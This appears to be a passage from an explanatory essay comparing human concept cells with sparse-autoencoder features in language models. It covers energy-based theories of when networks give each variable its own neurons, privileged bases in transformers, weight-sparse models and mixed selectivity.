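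A single feature also can't pick out every concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove that a feature calculated with ReLU can pick out a concept only if a flat boundary separates all examples of the concept from everything else. If each concept needs its own feature, 100 features can identify at most 100 concepts, but if pairs of features count as well, the 4,950 possible pairs raise the limit to 5,050. A concept may therefore correspond only to a combination of extracted features.

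The sparseness of features is no evidence of a parallel, because researchers impose it. A Top-K autoencoder with 4,000 features has a sparseness of 1%, the upper end of the estimate for the MTL, if they let 40 features be active at once, and 0.5% if they let 20. Lanza and colleagues used an autoencoder with at most 256 of its 131,072 features active at once, or 0.2%. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 features active at once on average, whatever their total number of features, so the sparseness was below 0.03% with the smallest autoencoder and below 0.001% with the largest, for the same layer of the same model.

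Researchers can test the causal effects of features, which they can't yet do with concept cells. Steering by setting a feature to ten times its natural maximum shows how the feature's direction can affect the model, but doesn't show what the feature normally does. Removing the feature's natural activity, as Bricken and colleagues did, is a better test of its usual role.

Removing one concept without affecting others is also hard. Fereidouni and colleagues compared interventions on features with the same interventions on the model's own units. When they switched off the features or units most active for a concept completely, features gave the more precise result in only 19 of 40 comparisons. With a gentler method, which reduced activity according to how likely it was to belong to the concept, features did better in 38 of 40. The extracted features therefore carry cleaner information about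 concepts than the units do, but switching off a single feature often does not remove just one concept.

### Comparing features with brain scans

If language models and brains organise meaning in similar ways, features extracted from a model should help predict brain activity. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, using functional MRI scans, which track changes in blood oxygen, from eight people who listened to 27 stories. They ran the same stories through GPT-2 XL and extracted 16,384 features from each layer they studied, about 50 of which were active at a time. They trained a linear model to predict activity at each point in the brain's language areas from these features, and tested it on other stories.

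GPT-4 sorted the features into types, such as those related to meaning and those related to grammar. Predictions from the meaning features correlated 0.285 with the measured brain activity, which was 94% of the best performance. These features also did better than random sets of features with the same total variance. A correlation of 0.285 is modest, accounting for about 8% of the variance, though brain scans are noisy.

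Guo and colleagues also used earlier brain studies to predict which of five language regions would respond most to each of five kinds of meaning, such as emotion or location. They made these predictions before looking at the results for the features. The predicted and observed patterns had a correlation of 0.72.

This is good evidence that the features separate broad kinds of meaning in a way that matches differences between brain regions. It doesn't show that any single feature has a counterpart in the brain, because the analysis combined many features of each kind in a linear model, which can mix them in any proportions. The original activity of GPT-2 XL predicted the scans about as well as its features did, with a peak correlation of 0.31, so the brain needn't use the same directions as the autoencoder.

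The results also provide little evidence about concept cells, because all five regions are in the cortex outside the MTL and a scan can't distinguish a few highly selective neurons from many that respond weakly.

### Applying the method to MTL neurons

Training an autoencoder on recordings of single MTL neurons would more directly test whether the neurons themselves are the natural units of the code. The autoencoder's loss depends only on lengths and angles, so it stays the same if the axes of the activity space are rotated, and the method has no built-in preference for single neurons. If its features still lined up with single neurons, this would support a code built from concept cells. If most features were spread over many neurons, and each of those neurons took part in several unrelated features, this would support Yan and Hayden's view that hippocampal neurons are polysemantic.

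Random firing could also produce the same alignment. A neuron that is usually silent but occasionally fires a burst at random creates a sparse pattern along its own axis, which the autoencoder would probably learn as a feature. Researchers would therefore need to show each picture several times and keep only the features that responded consistently.

The method might also find concepts that no single neuron reveals, as it did with Arabic script. The decoder that detected Summer in the film recordings had to be trained with labels for her appearances. An autoencoder is trained without labels, so if it produced a Summer feature, this would suggest she is one of the main things the population represents. The researchers could then test whether the feature also responded to her name.

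The main obstacle is the lack of data. Bricken and colleagues had 8 billion samples from all 512 units in a layer. The film recordings provide only about 10,000 half-second samples, with about 80 units per patient. At a sparseness of 0.54%, about 65% of concepts would not strongly activate any of a patient's recorded units. An autoencoder could easily miss these concepts or merge them with others.

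The sparseness of the resulting features would again depend on the researchers' settings. Researchers could check the method by simulating one population of concept cells and another with a distributed code, each with as many neurons and samples as the real recordings, and then running the method on both simulations and the recordings. If the two simulations produced similar features, researchers couldn't use the method to tell the codes apart with so little data.

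Researchers couldn't steer a feature in a patient's brain, but they could test whether it predicts behaviour. In the pronoun experiment, for example, a Shrek feature should be more active on trials where patients later decide that an ambiguous "he" means Shrek. If the feature predicted their answers better than any single neuron, that would be evidence that the combination of neurons carries information relevant to the decision.

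## When does a network give each variable its own neurons?

A linear decoder can read two variables as accurately from neurons that mix them as from neurons that carry them separately, provided the mixed activity is a rotation of the separate activity. The decoder can undo the rotation with weights of the same total size. There are infinitely many such rotations, and very few of them give each variable its own neurons. So if a network does use separate neurons, something other than ease of linear decoding must have favoured that arrangement.

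### Why energy can favour separate neurons

One possible reason a network gives each variable its own neurons is that a neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) considered this limit together with the energy that spikes use. They looked for the code with the lowest mean squared activity that still lets a linear decoder with weights of a fixed total size read every variable.

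Suppose two uncorrelated variables, *a* and *b*, each range from −1 to 1, with an average of 0 and a variance of *v*. A neuron that carries only *a* needs an offset of 1 to keep its activity from going negative. Its mean squared activity is then *v* + 1, so the total for two separate neurons, one for each variable, is 2*v* + 2.

If the neurons instead carry (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2, the division by √2 keeps the total variance at 2*v*. If every combination of values can occur, *a* + *b* can fall to −2, and so can *a* − *b*, when *a* is −1 and *b* is 1. Each neuron therefore needs an offset of √2 to keep its activity from going negative. Each offset adds 2 to that neuron's mean square, which brings the total mean square of the mixed code to 2*v* + 4.

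But suppose |*a*| + |*b*| never exceeds 1. Then neither *a* + *b* nor *a* − *b* falls below −1, so each mixed neuron needs an offset of only 1/√2, which adds 1/2. Separate neurons still need their full offsets, because each variable can reach −1 when the other is 0.

| Combinations that occur | Two separate neurons | Two mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2*v* + 2 | 2*v* + 4 |
| Only those where the sizes of *a* and *b* add up to 1 or less | 2*v* + 2 | 2*v* + 1 |

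Whittington and colleagues proved their result for independent variables, but Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* that independence isn't necessary. Whether each variable gets its own neurons depends mostly on which combinations of values occur, not on how often they occur. If *a* and *b* have a covariance of *c*, for example, the variance of one mixed neuron rises to *v* + *c* and the other's falls to *v* − *c*, so the total stays the same. The offsets depend only on the most extreme combinations, however rare they are.

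The exact condition takes a simple form for two variables that have an average of zero and whose lowest values are no farther from zero than their highest. Separate neurons are cheapest if, for every pair of non-zero weights *w*₁ and *w*₂,

(lowest *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*)² + 2*w*₁*w*₂ cov(*a*, *b*) > (*w*₁ × lowest *a*)² + (*w*₂ × lowest *b*)²

With both weights at 1/√2, the left side of the example is 2 and the right side is 1 when all combinations occur. With the restriction, the left side drops to 0.5, so mixing is more efficient.

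A much milder restriction is enough to favor mixing. If |*a*| + |*b*| can be at most *s*, where *s* is between 1 and 2, the mixed code has a cost of 2*v* + *s*². This is the lower cost when *s* is below √2 (about 1.41). A limit of √2 excludes only about 17% of the square of possible combinations, all at the corners.

Dorrell and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks, which the proof doesn't cover. One network received images with a single bright pixel and had to output which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. With non-negative units and penalties on energy use, the network learned to encode the two answers in separate units. Removing corner combinations from the training data made individual units encode both answers. Adding correlations that left the corners in place had less effect, even when the two answers were as informative about each other as they were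 with the corners removed.

The theory requires a network to reproduce every combination exactly, even one that occurs once in a million examples. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some errors, the most efficient code ignored very rare combinations, as real brains probably do.

### A gap in the energy argument

In October 2026, Whittington and colleagues corrected their proof after Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error. The proof holds only if each neuron's activity is a linear function of the variables, as in the example above.

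Suppose instead that each variable has an "on" neuron, which fires at max(0, *a*), and an "off" neuron, which fires at max(0, −*a*). Neither needs an offset, and their squared activities add up to *a*². Four such neurons for *a* and *b* use 2*v* of energy on average. Four neurons that split (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2 in the same way also use 2*v*, because the squares of the two mixtures add up to *a*² + *b*², so minimizing energy doesn't favor separate neurons. In the researchers' counterexample, a mixed on–off code uses half the energy of the best linear code with decoder weights of the same size.

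Real neurons are nonlinear, so the example can't show on its own that a brain should keep variables apart. But concepts may not need on–off pairs. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, worked out when a single type of neuron is cheaper for a variable that is never negative:

probability of zero > (mean)² / mean of squares

The right side is the Treves–Rolls sparseness of the variable. For a concept that is either present (1) or absent (0), this equals the probability that the concept is present, so a single type of neuron is more efficient whenever the concept is present less than half the time. That is true of almost any person or place. The result is consistent with cells that stay nearly silent until their concept appears, but it covers only one variable and doesn't show that two concepts need different cells.

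Another argument from Whittington and colleagues applies when only one of several categories is present at a time. For a given amount of energy, the categories are easiest to decode if their activity patterns are at right angles. This means that if you multiply any two patterns together neuron by neuron, the products add up to zero. Since activity can't be negative, each product must be zero, so no neuron can be active for both categories. The researchers suggest that this could explain "grandmother cells".

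This prediction is too strict for the MTL, where many neurons respond to several things. The proof assumes that all categories are equally common and that the decoder's required outputs for any two of them are equally different. A violin and a cello require similar outputs, so sharing neurons between them may be more efficient.

In the simulations, penalising activity to make it sparse separated categories, but it didn't separate variables that could all be active together.

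### What the theory predicts for people and places

If someone meets a friend in many different places, the theory predicts separate neurons for the friend and the places. If they only ever see a shop assistant in one shop, the most efficient code should include some neurons whose firing depends on both the assistant and the shop.

Existing human recordings don't match this prediction well. Bausch and colleagues showed every picture with every question, yet neurons that responded to both pictures and questions were more common than expected by chance. In Ison and colleagues' learning experiment, patients saw the paired pictures separately as well as together, so no combination was missing, but many neurons still began to respond to both pictures.

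Neither experiment is a fair test, because the theory describes the code that uses the least energy after long optimisation, not what happens within an hour. The theory also leaves out memory, which may need shared neurons to store an association. No published human MTL recordings seem to compare concepts that occur in every context with concepts that occur in only some. Dorrell and colleagues say the theory needs experimental validation.

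The closest evidence comes from grid cells in the entorhinal cortex of rodents, which fire at regularly spaced locations. In one 2019 experiment, where rewards were sometimes scattered at random, the grid cells continued to represent only space. In another, where rewards stayed in fixed places all day, the cells' firing locations shifted towards the rewards. Dorrell and colleagues trained simulated networks on a mixture of rooms with random and fixed rewards. The networks represented position and reward in separate units unless every room had fixed rewards.

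The theory explains both results, but the researchers already knew them, and the experiments differed in other ways. Researchers could run a stronger test by showing patients new characters over several days. Half the characters would appear in every location and half in only some, but patients would see both sets equally often. The theory predicts that more neurons would mix character and location for the characters limited to some locations.

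### Other pressures

Separate neurons also reduce interference during learning. Suppose a concept activates 200 neurons, and the brain learns a response to it by strengthening the connections from those neurons equally. If another concept shares 8 of the neurons, it will evoke 4% of the learned response. In a fully distributed code, where each concept activates a random half of all neurons, another concept will evoke about 50% of the response.

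Wiring may also matter. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) notes that long nerve fibres take up space and use energy, so the brain has reason to keep connections short. Random variation in firing could have a similar effect. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that a training penalty based on such noise produces modular networks that handle new combinations better.

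A shortage of neurons favours superposition instead. This effect is probably strong in language models, where features seem to far outnumber the units in a layer. The MTL has enough neurons to give each familiar object many of its own, but not enough to do the same for every possible combination of people, places and events.

### Which parts of a transformer have preferred axes?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have some parts where single units matter and others where they shouldn't. In a transformer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, each unit applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU to its own input. ReLU turns the activity (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the activity by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). Rotation therefore changes what the layer computes, so training can favor features that line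 up with units.

The residual stream, by contrast, is a list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to through weight matrices, which can mix the numbers in any way. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix to compensate leaves the model's output unchanged, so no position in the list should have a special role.

In practice, some positions do stand out. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 positions in its stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 positions sometimes took extreme values. They also measured kurtosis, which is higher when extreme values are more common and should be 3 if features point in random directions. It was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the activity.

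Models trained with random rotations built in performed as well as ordinary ones, so these axes weren't necessary for good performance. The researchers suspected that the axes came from Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the change to each weight separately. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that the preferred axes disappeared in a small model with 12 million parameters when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam. An unusually active position in the stream can therefore be a side effect of training rather than a sign that the position is dedicated to one concept.

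The activation function of a network's units also seems to affect separation. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) compared networks trained on 11 tasks. Some networks used softplus, a smooth function whose output is always positive, and others used tanh, whose output ranges from −1 to 1. The researchers took two very different tasks, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli, and scored how well they could impair each one without impairing the other.

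| Measure | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units specialised for one task | 74% | 30% |
| Score when removing groups of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Score when removing groups of directions after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The tanh network partly separated the tasks, but along directions that didn't line up with its units. The theory of non-negative activity predicts this. But tanh also levels off at both ends while softplus keeps rising, so the sign of the activity may not be the only cause.

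### Training networks to keep things apart

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to separate concepts by removing connections. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained. A unit with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others.

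The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without making it fail. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 parts and 9 connections. One unit detected an opening quotation mark, and another indicated whether it was single or double. A later step copied this information to the end of the text.

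These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The researchers had trouble keeping the circuits understandable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. On harder tasks, even their small models spread concepts over a few units that also did other things. The researchers suggest that a little superposition may be useful in itself.

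Whittington and colleagues had found that sparse weights did not separate variables in their much simpler networks. The variables in those networks were always active, whereas most features of computer code are usually absent. Gao and colleagues also allowed only about a quarter of the activity values at each point in the network to be non-zero, so sparse weights may not be the only cause of the separation.

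A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that researchers could explain many of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. But ordinary models may already separate variables more than researchers had thought. Arora and colleagues found that in language models without any special training, MLP units give as sparse a description of the model's computations as sparse autoencoder features do.

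### The case for mixing

In 2013, Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues studied the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and flexible behaviour, and argued that neurons that mix variables can be a better design than separate neurons for each variable. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* explains that the advantage comes from nonlinear mixing, in which a neuron's response to one variable depends on the value of another.

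Suppose an animal gets a reward if a shape is blue or square, but not both. Let *a* be 1 for blue and *b* be 1 for square, and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of *a* and *b* can predict the reward, because if blue and square each raise the score above the cutoff, a blue square raises it further. Neurons that mix *a* and *b* linearly don't help, because a weighted sum of their responses is still a weighted sum of *a* and *b*. But a neuron that fires only for blue squares carries the product *ab*, so a decoder can use *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, which is 1 for the two rewarded cases and 0 for the others.

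The benefit of nonlinear mixing grows with the number of combinations. With four pictures and five questions, a factorised code varies along at most 3 + 4 = 7 directions. Nonlinear mixing can spread the 20 combinations along 19 directions, so a linear decoder can learn any rule that divides them into two groups.

There is evidence that animals use such neurons. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes mice that had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one to find a reward. Relatively few neurons that responded to particular combinations were enough to represent the reward's direction accurately. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* that nonlinear mixing was more common in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys than in the parietal cortex.

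The disadvantage of conjunctive codes is that they generalise poorly. Whittington and colleagues suggest that mixing may suit animals that have practised a few types of trial many times, while separate neurons suit tasks with new combinations. Linear mixing might offer some of the advantages of each. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* describes a proposal that linearly mixed neurons help animals apply what they have learned to new conditions.

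Learning may also reduce mixing. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that prefrontal activity in two macaques varied along fewer directions as they learned a rule like the one about blue and square shapes. Extensive mixing may therefore be more useful before an animal knows which combinations matter, and a simpler code may take over afterwards. Mixing is also not always random. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* reports that prefrontal and parietal neurons formed clusters whose members responded similarly.

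Some apparent mixing may come from the analysis. If an animal tracks three objects whose positions are correlated, and researchers measure only two of them, a neuron that responds only to the third can seem to respond to both of the others. *INTENSE* (2026) attributes about 40% of the apparent mixed selectivity in a set of hippocampal recordings to correlations between behaviours, while the rest seemed to be real.

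The human MTL doesn't seem to rely heavily on nonlinear mixing, at least in the task Bausch and colleagues used. The right answer for the same two pictures could change with the question, so the brain had to combine pictures and questions nonlinearly somewhere. But interactions between picture and question were barely stronger in the MTL recordings than in shuffled data, so most of that combining probably happened in other neurons.
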